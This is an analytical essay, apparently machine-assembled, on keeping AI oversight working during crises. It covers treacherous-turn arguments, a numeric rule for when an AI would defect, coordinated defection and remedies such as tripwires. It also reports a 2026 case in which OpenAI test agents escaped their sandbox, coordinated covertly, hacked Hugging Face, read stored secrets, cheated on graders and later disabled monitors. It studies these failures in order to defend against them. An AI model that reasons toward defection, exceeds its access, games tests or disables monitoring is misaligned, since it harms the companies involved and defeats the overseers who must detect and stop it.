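# Designing AI oversight that holds when human institutions are in crisis

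## Why AI systems might defect during a crisis

Companies and governments rely on people to oversee the AI systems they use, which means watching, correcting, restricting or stopping them. Engineers read a system's logs, reviewers look into actions that automated monitors have flagged, and managers decide whether to withdraw a permission or shut the system down. Auditors, regulators and courts provide further oversight, as do police and armed forces in the last resort.

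Oversight weakens when the institutions behind it weaken. A war can call staff away, a cyberattack can cut the network that carries alerts, and after a coup it may be unclear who has the authority to order a shutdown. These crises create low-oversight windows, periods when people are less likely than usual to notice or stop misconduct. Smaller windows occur in ordinary times too, such as holiday weekends. An AI system might behave well until a window opens and then defect, which means acting against its overseers' known wishes after a period of apparent cooperation. If so, developers who test their safeguards on a normal, fully staffed day learn little about how those safeguards would perform during a low-oversight window.

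### Christiano's scenario

The argument linking defection to crises comes mostly from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend). In *What failure looks like*, a post on the web forum LessWrong (paulfchristiano, 2019), Christiano argues that machine learning tries out enormous numbers of policies, or rules for choosing actions, and keeps the ones that score well in training. Once those policies understand the world well enough, a policy that seeks influence for its own ends will also score well, because people only trust systems that do. Developers therefore can't tell from a high score alone whether they have the system they wanted or one that is waiting for a chance to defect.

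Christiano writes that he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals would make influence useful, and few would match the intended goal, which is a reason to expect many influence-seekers. But training changes a system in small steps, so the system might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it is sophisticated enough for training to reward influence-seeking.

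Suppose some influence-seeking AI systems do get through. Early on they are useful and look harmless, so businesses and governments give them more work. Occasionally one fails flagrantly, as when an automated corporation takes money and disappears. People correct the small failures, and if they do this well, they may never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to prompt a larger response. Meanwhile society depends more and more on automation, until it could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. An influence-seeking system then has more to gain from its position after a catastrophe than from cooperating with existing institutions.

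Christiano expects an unrecoverable breakdown to come during a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, for two reasons. First, a crisis supplies the initial shock. A few systems go wrong, the disturbance spreads, and other systems face conditions unlike anything in their training, while frightened people make mistakes of their own. Second, a society's capacity to recover varies from month to month. If dependence on automation slowly reduces that capacity, recovery will very likely first become impossible when capacity is already low for some other reason.

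In this story, the crisis triggers a fault already present in the systems. In the comments under his post, Christiano explicitly listed war among the factors that make the risk worse, which he said people should keep separate from the question of whether there is a risk at all.

### Strong systems and weak overseers

Writers on AI risk call the general pattern a treacherous turn. A system cooperates while that serves its goals and defects when defecting would serve them better. In the classic version, popularized by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the system defects because it has become powerful, while in Christiano's version it can also do so because its overseers have weakened.

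A small piece of arithmetic shows how close the two are. Let *s* be the system's estimate of its chance of success if it defects, *G* the gain from success and *C* the cost of failure (retraining, say, or deletion). If carrying on as before counts as zero, defection has the higher expected value when

*s* × *G* > (1 − *s*) × *C*,

which is the same as *s* > *C* / (*G* + *C*). With *G* = 1 and *C* = 3 the threshold is 0.75. In calm times, suppose, the system puts its chance at 0.6. Defecting is then worth 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, and it cooperates. A crisis empties the control rooms and the chance goes up to 0.8. Defecting is now worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the system defects. Nobody has retrained it, and its goals and abilities are what they were the day before.

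In terms of odds, the rule is to defect when *s* / (1 − *s*) exceeds *C* / *G*, which here is 3 to 1. As a crude model, suppose the odds of success equal the system's capability divided by the strength of oversight. A system with a 0.6 chance of success has odds of 1.5, so it reaches the threshold if its capability doubles or if oversight loses half its strength. Oversight can weaken that much overnight, for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, and hardly anyone measures it, whereas capability tends to grow over months and developers test for it.

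The numbers are invented, and the rule simplifies in important ways. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on solving the alignment problem, gives a fuller list of the conditions under which going rogue is rational for an AI system. The system must make plans, choose among them by some criterion and act on them. Saying that it "wants" something is shorthand for that criterion and implies nothing about feelings. It must also care about outcomes far enough ahead to make use of any power it gets. Finally, its overall incentives must favour defection, which depends on how much it values what it could gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how bad failure would be, and how satisfactory its best cooperative option is.

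Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who considers stealing $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She weighs the money against life on the run, her dislike of lying and stealing, the risk of prison, and how much she likes her job. If we add a crisis to this example, and the security team has evacuated the building, she is more likely to get away with it. But she still may not do it if she likes her job and thinks theft is wrong.

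If the value of staying cooperative rises from zero to 0.4, the chance of success needed to make defection worthwhile rises to (0.4 + 3) / (1 + 3) = 0.85, so a crisis that lifts that chance to 0.8 is no longer enough. Carlsmith distinguishes between controlling a system's motivations and controlling its options. A crisis mostly weakens control over options. Any good motivations that training has put into a system don't depend on staff being at work, which is a reason to care about them even for someone who mainly trusts restrictions and monitoring.

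Shulman (2010) makes an early form of this comparison in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, a paper on the claim that almost any goal gives an AI system reason to gather resources and protect itself. Shulman argued that for systems that could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity, a lower chance of success also weakens the motive to choose conflict over cooperation. This is reassuring in calm conditions but less so when conditions change, because anything that raises the chance of success also strengthens the motive.

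A system can also wait until it is stronger. Suppose the system from the example, with the value of cooperation again set to zero, expects that in two years it will be strong enough to succeed with probability 0.95. Defecting then would be worth 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.8, while defecting in today's crisis is worth 0.2. Waiting is better if the system thinks it has more than a one in four chance of still being in service, unchanged, in two years. So a system that expects to grow stronger and stay in place would let many crises pass. The crisis version of the treacherous turn better fits systems that developers will probably replace before they are strong enough to act against a functioning society. Carlsmith makes a related distinction. The classic argument assumes an AI with such an advantage over everyone else that it hardly needs to consider failure, and he hopes people can avoid building one.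 Crises matter most in a broader condition, which he thinks is much harder to avoid, where humanity keeps its power only because AI systems choose not to take it or because efforts to restrict them succeed.

### Many systems at once

A single misbehaving AI system is usually manageable, and might be more so in a world full of AI, since other systems would notice and report it. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, Christiano (2023) considered why many systems might defect together. He imagined an economy in which AI runs factories and data centres, writes most code and does most of the monitoring of other AI. In that economy, trying to take over is a reasonable strategy for any one system if and only if the others are going to try it too.

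That gives two stable situations, which Christiano compared to a revolt or a coup. In one, every system expects the others to stay loyal, so each stays loyal for fear of them. In the other, every system expects the others to defect, so nothing deters it from defecting too. His leading example of a shock that could tip the first into the second was a "hot war", because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect, gives cover for strange events and hinders a response.

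The decision rule can account for whether other systems join. Suppose a system has a 0.3 chance of success alone and a 0.9 chance if most of the others join. If *q* is its confidence that they will, its overall chance is 0.3 + 0.6*q*, and the threshold of 0.75 requires *q* to exceed 0.75. If a crisis raises the chance of succeeding alone to 0.6, the overall chance becomes 0.6 + 0.3*q*, and *q* need only exceed 0.5. Each system that defects gives the others more reason to expect more to join, so a few early defections could start a cascade.

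A public crisis can also raise *q* without the systems communicating. Each can see the event and infer that the others see it and are making the same inference. Game theorists call a choice that people converge on without communicating, because it stands out, a Schelling point. Convergence is easier within a model lineage, a group of AI models descended from the same base model or training process, because a system can predict its relatives by working out what it would do itself. The risk is worse if the monitors belong to the lineage too, since the result would be a common-cause failure, in which several components fail together because they share a flaw or a trigger.

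Human security forces have behaved somewhat like this. In Romania, the army fired on demonstrators in December 1989. On the 22nd, after state broadcasts announced the defence minister's death, units across the country stopped defending Nicolae Ceaușescu, and many soldiers joined the crowds within hours. In Moscow in August 1991, some tank crews sent against the Russian parliament turned to guard it, and elite commandos refused to storm it. A soldier who refuses orders alone faces a court martial but risks very little if everyone else refuses too, and a dramatic public event helps him judge whether they are likely to. These forces did not coordinate by public signal alone, though, because officers telephoned one another and, in Romania, a new minister ordered troops back to barracks. The AI agents that attacked the platform Hugging Face in July 2026 also exchanged messages, and no public crisis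 prompted them. Whether AI systems would ever coordinate on an event without communicating remains conjecture.

### Objections

Crises can make people more vigilant. Armies go on alert, companies put extra staff on shift, and governments take emergency powers that would let them shut down a data centre more easily than usual. Some crises will therefore lower the chance of a successful defection. But the extra attention goes mainly to the crisis itself and improves oversight of AI only incidentally. People under pressure may also give AI more to do. The net effect could be to raise or lower the chance of a successful defection, and it probably differs between the first day of an emergency, when everyone is alert, and the sixth week.

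AI systems also depend on electricity, cooling, spare parts and new chips, which wars and disasters threaten. A system that brings down the society running the power stations could bring itself down too. In terms of the rule, such a crisis shrinks the prize: if *G* falls from 1 to 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.75 to about 0.86, and the system with a 0.8 chance stays cooperative. I̶t̶

 is a strong objection for as long as people run the power stations and the chip factories, and a weaker one in the heavily automated economy that Christiano describes. It also suggests which crises deserve most attention. A blackout hurts overseers and machines alike. A contested government, an epidemic among staff or a long public holiday removes the people and leaves the data centres humming.

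Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, raised a third objection in the comments on Christiano's 2019 post. He argued that the systems with the most influence have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police each other and strengthen the mechanisms that prevent one. By analogy, he wrote, the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at the same moment, but that doesn't make such coups likely.

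Wei Dai, a fellow commenter, replied instead of Christiano. Dai was also unsure of the argument, but suggested that past a certain point a catastrophe might be a faster or surer way for AI systems to gain influence than working within the rules. The systems might expect people to take back the influence they had lost, hope to seize resources in the confusion, or expect desperate people to give them more power to deal with the emergency. As for the coups, Dai pointed to China's warlord era, when many military commanders broke away without any strong agreement among themselves. Ngo answered that the key question was whether enough systems could coordinate while others opposed them. He thought this would be difficult for systems about as powerful as companies and fairly easy for systems about as powerful as countries. Dai asked whether systems wouldn't eventually reach the level of countries.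 Ngo said they probably would, but that he was "pretty uncertain".

Ngo's point is partly right. A system with a secure and valuable position gains a lot from cooperating and would lose a lot if its defection failed, so under the rule it should be the last to defect. Systems with little to protect, such as a model that its developer is about to retire, are more likely to defect first. If the well-placed systems kept cooperating, a cascade would stall early, which gives overseers some reason to want a few of them to be of a different make from the rest.

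Ngo later went back to the post for examples and found it vague. He complained that it does not say what the failing systems would be doing, or whether they would need control of armies or basic infrastructure for the damage to be irrecoverable, and he lowered his confidence in the scenario. The criticism is fair. In the 2023 talk, Christiano himself put the chance of such outcomes at no more than "tens of percent" and said that if the underlying problems were real, clear experimental evidence would probably turn up in advance.

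Replying to Carl Shulman, who wanted the scenario to be franker about robot armies, Christiano also conceded that human unity and stability are a stopgap, and said he did not want to make them look like a solution. If AI systems keep growing more capable and their motives stay wrong, they will eventually be able to defeat a society that is in perfect order. Even good crisis safeguards only give people more time before that point, and do not correct the motives.

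### Defection and ordinary error

An AI system without bad motives can still do more harm when a crisis weakens oversight. Suppose an agent that pays a hospital's suppliers misreads a changed file format and starts sending money to the wrong accounts. On a normal morning, a clerk notices by ten o'clock. In the second week of a cyberattack, with the clerk at home and alerts going to a server that is down, the error may continue for days. The mistake is no more likely than before, but it lasts longer. Low oversight makes deliberate defection more likely as well as longer-lasting, and a system that can choose when to defect will face oversight at its weakest rather than at its average level.

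The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report on AI and global security, uses a standard formula in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. An analyst can estimate threat and vulnerability separately for ordinary error, but not for a system that responds to weak oversight, because greater vulnerability then increases the threat. The report allows for this in scenarios with very autonomous AI, where gaps in oversight could lead to a loss of control and so turn the AI itself into a threat.

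The same report describes three broad views of where AI is going, and only one, "autonomous power", makes deliberate defection a central worry. People who see AI as a "normal technology", powerful but manageable, expect trouble from brittle deployments and from staff who trust AI too much. They still have good reason to want safeguards that hold in a crisis, because an unattended error can do harm whatever the system's motives. In Christiano's scenario, systems that simply can't handle the situation make the disorder worse, which gives influence-seeking systems an opportunity to defect.

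Many safeguards work against both defection and error. A cap on how much money an agent can move in an hour limits the damage whether the agent is confused or hostile. So do permissions that expire and a tested procedure for returning to manual work. Designing a system to stop when it loses its control signal (failing closed) rather than carry on (failing open) also protects against both, though it can be disastrous where stopping is itself dangerous, as in a hospital or a power station. Other measures mainly address one problem. Training on more varied data reduces mistakes but does little about a system that behaves well only while someone is watching. Keeping separate systems from exchanging messages hinders conspiracies but won't catch an error such as a misread file. Even a safeguard that works against both may not work equally well against each, since a hostile system that knows about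 a fixed limit can stay beneath it, while an erring one may run into it.

### Three remedies

The first remedy is to make some restrictions automatic, so that they hold even when nobody is paying attention. A tripwire is a preset condition that triggers a restriction or halt without a human decision. An authority lease is a permission that ends at a set time unless someone renews it. Both need a safe state, chosen in advance, in which people can leave the system with little supervision. In the decision rule, these measures keep oversight from falling below a minimum level. The second remedy is to run fleets of differing models and release each new model in stages, so that a single flaw or signal doesn't reach all of them at once. This includes keeping a reserve version, an older and better-understood model or program that is ready to replace the current one. The third is to test with oversight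 already degraded. A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would hold if the AI system were trying to defeat them, and the proposal is to run such evaluations with half the staff missing, the alerts delayed and the person who can order a shutdown out of reach.

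## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 and the alerts that preceded it

In July 2026, a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any person telling them to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, in an environment it believed was closed to the internet. Some of the agents looked outside that environment for help with the test. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI called this the first known case of a collective of automated agents attacking without authorization.

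OpenAI was not in a crisis when this happened. It had money, on-call staff and monitoring tools, one of which raised an alarm two weeks before the attack. The case shows how oversight can fail in fairly easy conditions, and it gives a baseline for judging how it might fail in hard ones.

### Eight weeks of signals

The first signal came in late May. Agents in several training runs had started leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, which OpenAI provided so that they could install programs. The notes grew into a message board, although OpenAI intended most of these agents to work in isolation. By Tuesday 26 May, some agents had also broken the rules of their environment by reaching the internet. Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw instances of the internet access. OpenAI's report does not describe any action that followed.

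On Saturday 27 June a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Responders worked out most of what was happening. They traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package store as an improvised message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents continued for another week, until the volume of their activity brought down the package store late on 4 July. A monitoring alert followed on Sunday 5 July. This time responders found that someone had created unauthorized accounts and gained administrator-level control of the store. They took it offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had found and had a rebuilt version running within hours. Cyber evaluations resumed on Tuesday 7 July.

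The rebuild happened to wipe the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know the board existed and did not understand what the agents' communication meant. One team had seen the board in May, and the June responders had identified it only eight days earlier, but neither finding reached the people deciding whether to restart. They seem to have treated the outage as a break-in to one piece of software, which they repaired.

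Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by the afternoon. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, going from one foothold to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI still knew nothing about it. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its own data (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

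By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal systems, and at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July their activity there set off the alert that finally led to a response. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords, including credentials for OpenAI's own cybersecurity monitoring tool. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had collected and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them while dealing with its intruder. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the two companies had been investigating the same incident.

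Stopping everything took longer still. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July they had to shut down one more version, which they had found only after that report. Staff can fully carry out an order to stop an AI system only if they have a complete list of where it is running.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two employees of METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported the scale of the attack in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents later took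 part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report gave no such count, but the company accepted METR's figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

These figures are approximate. The researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data also lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. More important for oversight, OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies were outside their remit, so the history of who saw which alert and what they did about it comes from OpenAI alone.

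The agents were trying to pass the test. Some of its tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they got them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They gained nothing from the effort, because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

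Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, but most of those on the message board at the time joined anyway. A few declined, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. The incident gives little support to Christiano's hope that other AI systems would notice and report a misbehaving one, because the objections that OpenAI quotes appear in agents' private reasoning or on the message board, not in any warning to a person.

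An agent that knowingly exceeds its task in this way meets part of the definition of defection. But neither report suggests that the agents waited until human oversight was weak. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to the automated graders. They behaved as if they were so intent on scoring well that they would break into systems to do it.

### Weekends

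All four events touched a weekend, which looks suspicious at first. The June alert came on a Saturday. The package store failed on Saturday 4 July, Independence Day in the United States, and the response came on the Sunday. The attack on Hugging Face peaked on Saturday 11 July and ran through the 12th, and the final alert came on Sunday 19 July. If each event had fallen on a random day of the week, the chance of all four touching a weekend would be (2/7)⁴, or about 1 in 150.

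That calculation is very weak evidence because it uses four dates that someone chose afterwards. OpenAI's timeline contains many others. Agents first reached the internet through the package store on a Tuesday, gained administrator access to it on a Friday, got back onto the internet on a Wednesday and found a batch of Hugging Face credentials on a Friday. METR's data also suggest an ordinary explanation for the Saturday peak. OpenAI launched additional sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, so more of them were running that weekend.

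Staff absences don't explain the failures either. The May signal reached a team during the working week, and people answered the June alert. The response on 5 July, a Sunday on a holiday weekend, was quicker and more forceful than the response to either of them.

OpenAI's own decisions created the period of low oversight in July. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, OpenAI explains that it already had chain-of-thought monitors, AI systems that read the reasoning a model writes out. It used them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It had also left out the safeguards it applies to public products so that the test would show the models' full capabilities. As a result, even during normal working hours, OpenAI monitored agents that were trained for persistence and assigned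 to hacking less closely than it monitored its coding assistants.

### The decision of 27 June

Outside coverage soon treated the handling of the alerts as the main story. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) makes this argument in its title, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the June decision. OpenAI largely agrees. In its technical report, it concedes that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and in the accompanying post it says they "should" have.

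Neither document explains why the on-call staff let the run continue. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on LessWrong, criticises the technical report for including essentially none of the employees' reasoning. The obvious guess is that staff took the alerts as a sign that the test was going well, since a hacking test sets off alarms that look like hacking. If they also believed that the environment was sealed, letting the run finish would have seemed harmless.

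An example with invented numbers shows why this is a trap. Suppose that one in twenty alerts from hacking tests indicates a real escape. Someone who stops a run only when an escape seems more likely than not will never stop one because of an alert alone, and will be right nineteen times out of twenty. But if failing to stop a real escape does a hundred times as much harm as a needless pause, it makes sense to pause whenever the chance of an escape is above about 1 in 100. On almost every alert, the policy that would have prevented the attack requires a pause, while a sensible person with a good record would let the run continue.

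It is easy to be wise about this afterwards, and OpenAI's staff presumably handle many alerts that come to nothing. Still, by the time they gave their advice, the June responders had gone well past a bare alert. They knew that agents were communicating through an improvised channel and moving through the network. Somebody senior needed to hear that, whatever happened to the run. OpenAI now plans to specify which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who can pause a run or approve restarting it. (The last of these is a question that the US kill-switch bills of 2026 raise for governments.)

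### Relying less on staff

OpenAI announced new monitoring rules on 18 August and gave more detail in the reports of 26 August. The rules reduce what staff have to do at each step of handling a problem, from noticing it and hearing about it to deciding what it means and stopping the system.

Detection is now mostly automatic. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the word or part of a word it produces at each step. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The goal is to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. These requirements cover all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6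 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack, can use tools. For OpenAI's more powerful Astra models, they cover every use with tools. In May, detection depended on a team happening to see an agent at work, in a kind of run that the monitors may not have covered.

The most severe alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, now page someone at any hour. The response no longer depends on office hours, but a person still has to wake up, find a laptop and understand the message.

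The third rule addresses the mistake made in June. OpenAI now expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false positive. Previously, a run continued until somebody was confident enough to stop it. A tired or inexperienced responder who cannot make sense of the alert will therefore pause the run, which usually does less harm than wrongly letting it continue.

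This rule might not have stopped the June run. The alert was accurate, so it was not a false positive in the ordinary sense. But a responder might still have marked it as one, reasoning that hacking is expected in a hacking test. The rule works only if "false positive" means that the agents did not cross the boundary, rather than that their behaviour has a familiar explanation.

The 30-minute rule would probably have made more difference on 19 July. If staff had applied it to that day's alert, they would have paused the runs by about 12:35, two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. Even if the alert had taken the full 30 minutes to reach them, they would have had more than an hour and a half to spare.

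Automatic monitoring, paging and the pause rule still depend on someone responding. They help when staff are slow, asleep or unsure, but not if a cyberattack has cut off their phones or they have fled the city. In August OpenAI said it was working on infrastructure to terminate evaluations if the people it pages do not respond within a short period. This would be a tripwire in the full sense, and it is the step that matters most for a crisis. OpenAI describes fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as its end goal.

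OpenAI has since introduced parts of this in a central service named Control Room, as The Insider reports in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, an article in Russian. Every research task gets its own identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before it returns an answer. If someone has stopped the task, Control Room denies the request. The monitor, which is itself an AI model, can also stop a task. The model's output can continue for up to 35 seconds after the decision to stop it, because the software keeps each permission for a short time before requesting a new one.

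If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, the system fails closed, blocking all requests to the models until the service recovers. OpenAI had already applied this to research on its most advanced models and was about to extend it to the rest. Each task in effect holds an authority lease that lasts about half a minute. Software renews the lease, so renewals would continue with no staff present as long as no monitor flagged a problem. Control Room guards against technical failure, but a crisis can easily leave staff absent as well, and a rule for unanswered pages would guard against that.

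Some protections work without anyone responding, even on a public holiday. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and cuts entire clusters off from the network. But OpenAI thought it had restricted the July agents' access too, and it says in the same post that the incident showed why it should not rely on isolation alone.

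Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, roughly an extra 20 units for every 100 that the monitored models use, although Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* notes that the share varies between workloads. A company can spare that in a good year, but with a data centre down or customers waiting, cutting the monitors would be an obvious saving. That is a reason to make the monitor a condition of running the model, so that nobody can quietly drop it under pressure. Mint's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters the August measures were "by no means sufficient" because models are improving so fast.

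### Testing the new monitors

OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the recorded activity from July. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This fits the August report's claim that the monitors would have paged someone more than a day ahead.

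Thirty hours is a long time for an on-call team, so the result is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI itself. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached an outside website just after midnight on 8 July, about three days before the first data leaked from Hugging Face. The 30 hours presumably run from a later escape, on the night of 9 July, so it is unclear whether the new system would have caught the earlier one. OpenAI has also said that, for its investigation, it used hindsight to make its monitoring better at recognising the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. If the system in the replay included those improvements, it had an advantage that it will not have in the next incident.

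A replay also cannot show how agents would act under the new monitoring. The monitors were not running during the July attack, and agents that knew about them might reason less openly or give up sooner. A replay also cannot show what the person receiving the alert would do, which was the step that failed in June. Only an exercise with real staff could test that.

A case from September is better evidence on this point because it involved a live model and a live responder. During training, a model exploited a configuration error and reached the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. That was much faster than in July, when OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to discover its own part in it. The Insider also reports that OpenAI then paused training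 of its most powerful models and resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. Again, the account comes from the company, and a single success is little evidence of how often the system misses something. Because someone was there to review the alert within three minutes, the case also provides no evidence about what happens when nobody answers one.

### When the monitor goes quiet

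On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had switched off alerts or monitoring in code they were editing, and that it could not yet satisfactorily explain why (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, 2026; The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). This was a new kind of problem, as METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases from earlier in the year, contains no case in which agents had taken effective steps to disable monitors.

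Staff on duty cannot tell a working monitor with nothing to report from one that no longer exists, because the screen is quiet in both cases. A cyberattack on the alert server or a power cut would also stop alerts, so the problem does not depend on what the agents intended. It will be most common when people have the least time to investigate.

The remedy is to require regular evidence that the monitor is working. For example, the monitor could send a signal every minute, and the system that runs the model could stop if three signals in a row failed to arrive. An agent that deleted the monitor would then halt its own work within about three minutes. The signals would have to come from somewhere the agent cannot edit, or it could copy them along with the rest of the code. The monitor would also need occasional test alarms, because it can be running and still fail to recognise trouble. OpenAI's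 August plan includes automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work as intended, and Control Room continually looks for models running outside it.

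## Content moderation without its human reviewers in March 2020

In March 2020, Facebook sent all its content reviewers home because of Covid-19, and YouTube sent home many of its reviewers. The automated systems the reviewers had supervised kept running. Both companies publish quarterly figures on what they remove, so the second quarter of 2020 is a natural experiment in taking the people out of a large automated system, though a rough one, because there was no control group and the reviewers came back gradually. By August, most of Facebook's reviewers were working again, this time from home.

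### Flags, reviewers and appeals

Normally, a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, flagged suspicious material. A person then decided whether it broke the rule, and a user who disagreed could appeal. The reviewers' decisions also helped train the classifiers. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) mentions that reviewers cleared millions of videos each quarter that the software had flagged.

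A classifier that is often wrong can still be useful if a person checks its flags, because a bad flag only wastes a reviewer's time. Google's *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices* explains that the company deliberately configured its systems this way, to pick out content that "may" violate its policies. When no reviewer is available to check a flag, the company has to decide whether a possible violation is enough to remove a video.

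The companies expected moderation to suffer. Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that Facebook might be "a little less effective" for a while, and Twitter promised not to permanently suspend any account based only on automated action (Michigan Public, 2020).

### More removals at YouTube

YouTube chose to let its software remove videos without human review, knowing that some of them would be harmless. The other option it saw was to remove only what its remaining reviewers had time to check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up.

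YouTube's video removals rose from 6.1 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second, according to Tubefilter (2020). YouTube wrote in a post that removals more than doubled, but those totals give a rise of 87%. Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, about four times as many as before. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%.

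There were about 159,000 more appeals than in the first quarter and about 120,000 more reinstatements, which would mean that about three in four of the additional appeals succeeded. This estimate is crude, because YouTube also assigned more resources to appeals, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that YouTube changed how it counted them in June 2020. Still, it suggests that the software's additional removals were considerably less accurate than the usual ones.

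It is impossible to say from a count of removals how much less accurate moderation became. The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of all removals, which is roughly a minimum for the error rate. If the videos that nobody appealed had been wrongly removed as often as the appealed ones, the rate would be 50%, or 5.7 million videos. The true rate is probably much closer to 1.4%, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a case. The count doesn't measure harm prevented either, because 42% of the removed videos had no views, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

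YouTube treated some harms differently from others, knowingly accepting lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, and the child safety removals included some innocent dares and challenges. To limit the damage, YouTube stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that count against a channel, for videos removed without human review, unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. Tubefilter noted that the number of channels removed stayed at roughly 2 million, so people probably lost individual videos to the additional mistakes much more often than whole channels.

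In September YouTube began to bring back human reviewers, of whom it had about 10,000. The Financial Times story quoted in *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020) describes the machines as overzealous, and Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, acknowledged that they could not be as precise as people.

### Fewer removals at Facebook

Moderating posts about suicide and self-injury is some of Facebook's most sensitive work, and the number of these posts it acted on fell from 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 911,000 in the second. On Instagram, which it also owns, the number fell from 1.3 million to 275,000. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, attributed both declines to the shortage of reviewers.

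In Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), Guy Rosen, then the company's vice president of integrity, told reporters that this material needed people to make the finer judgements, and that reviewers could not reasonably look at such graphic images at home with their families around them. Facebook therefore brought a small number of reviewers back into offices and used AI to rank the queue so that they saw the most urgent cases, such as live videos, first.

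Rosen also described how the software applies one reviewer's decision to many identical or similar posts. When a reviewer is absent, Facebook loses these automatic removals as well as the reviewer's own. If each decision to remove a post normally leads to ten automatic removals, a thousand missing decisions leave eleven thousand posts up.

The Instagram figure is better evidence than the Facebook one. Facebook's *CSER Data Snapshots* (2020) shows that Facebook acted on 2.5 million and 5 million suicide and self-injury posts in the last two quarters of 2019, so its count already varied widely. The count had also dropped to 1.7 million in a quarter when reviewers were at work for most of the time. Instagram's count had stayed between 800,000 and 1.3 million for three quarters before it fell by almost 80%.

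Over the same months, Facebook's removals and other actions against hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million. Rosen attributed the increase to better detection and more automation in several languages. So the difference between YouTube and Facebook is partly due to the kinds of content involved. Enforcement actions rose where a company trusted its software to act alone and fell where content had to wait for a human reviewer.

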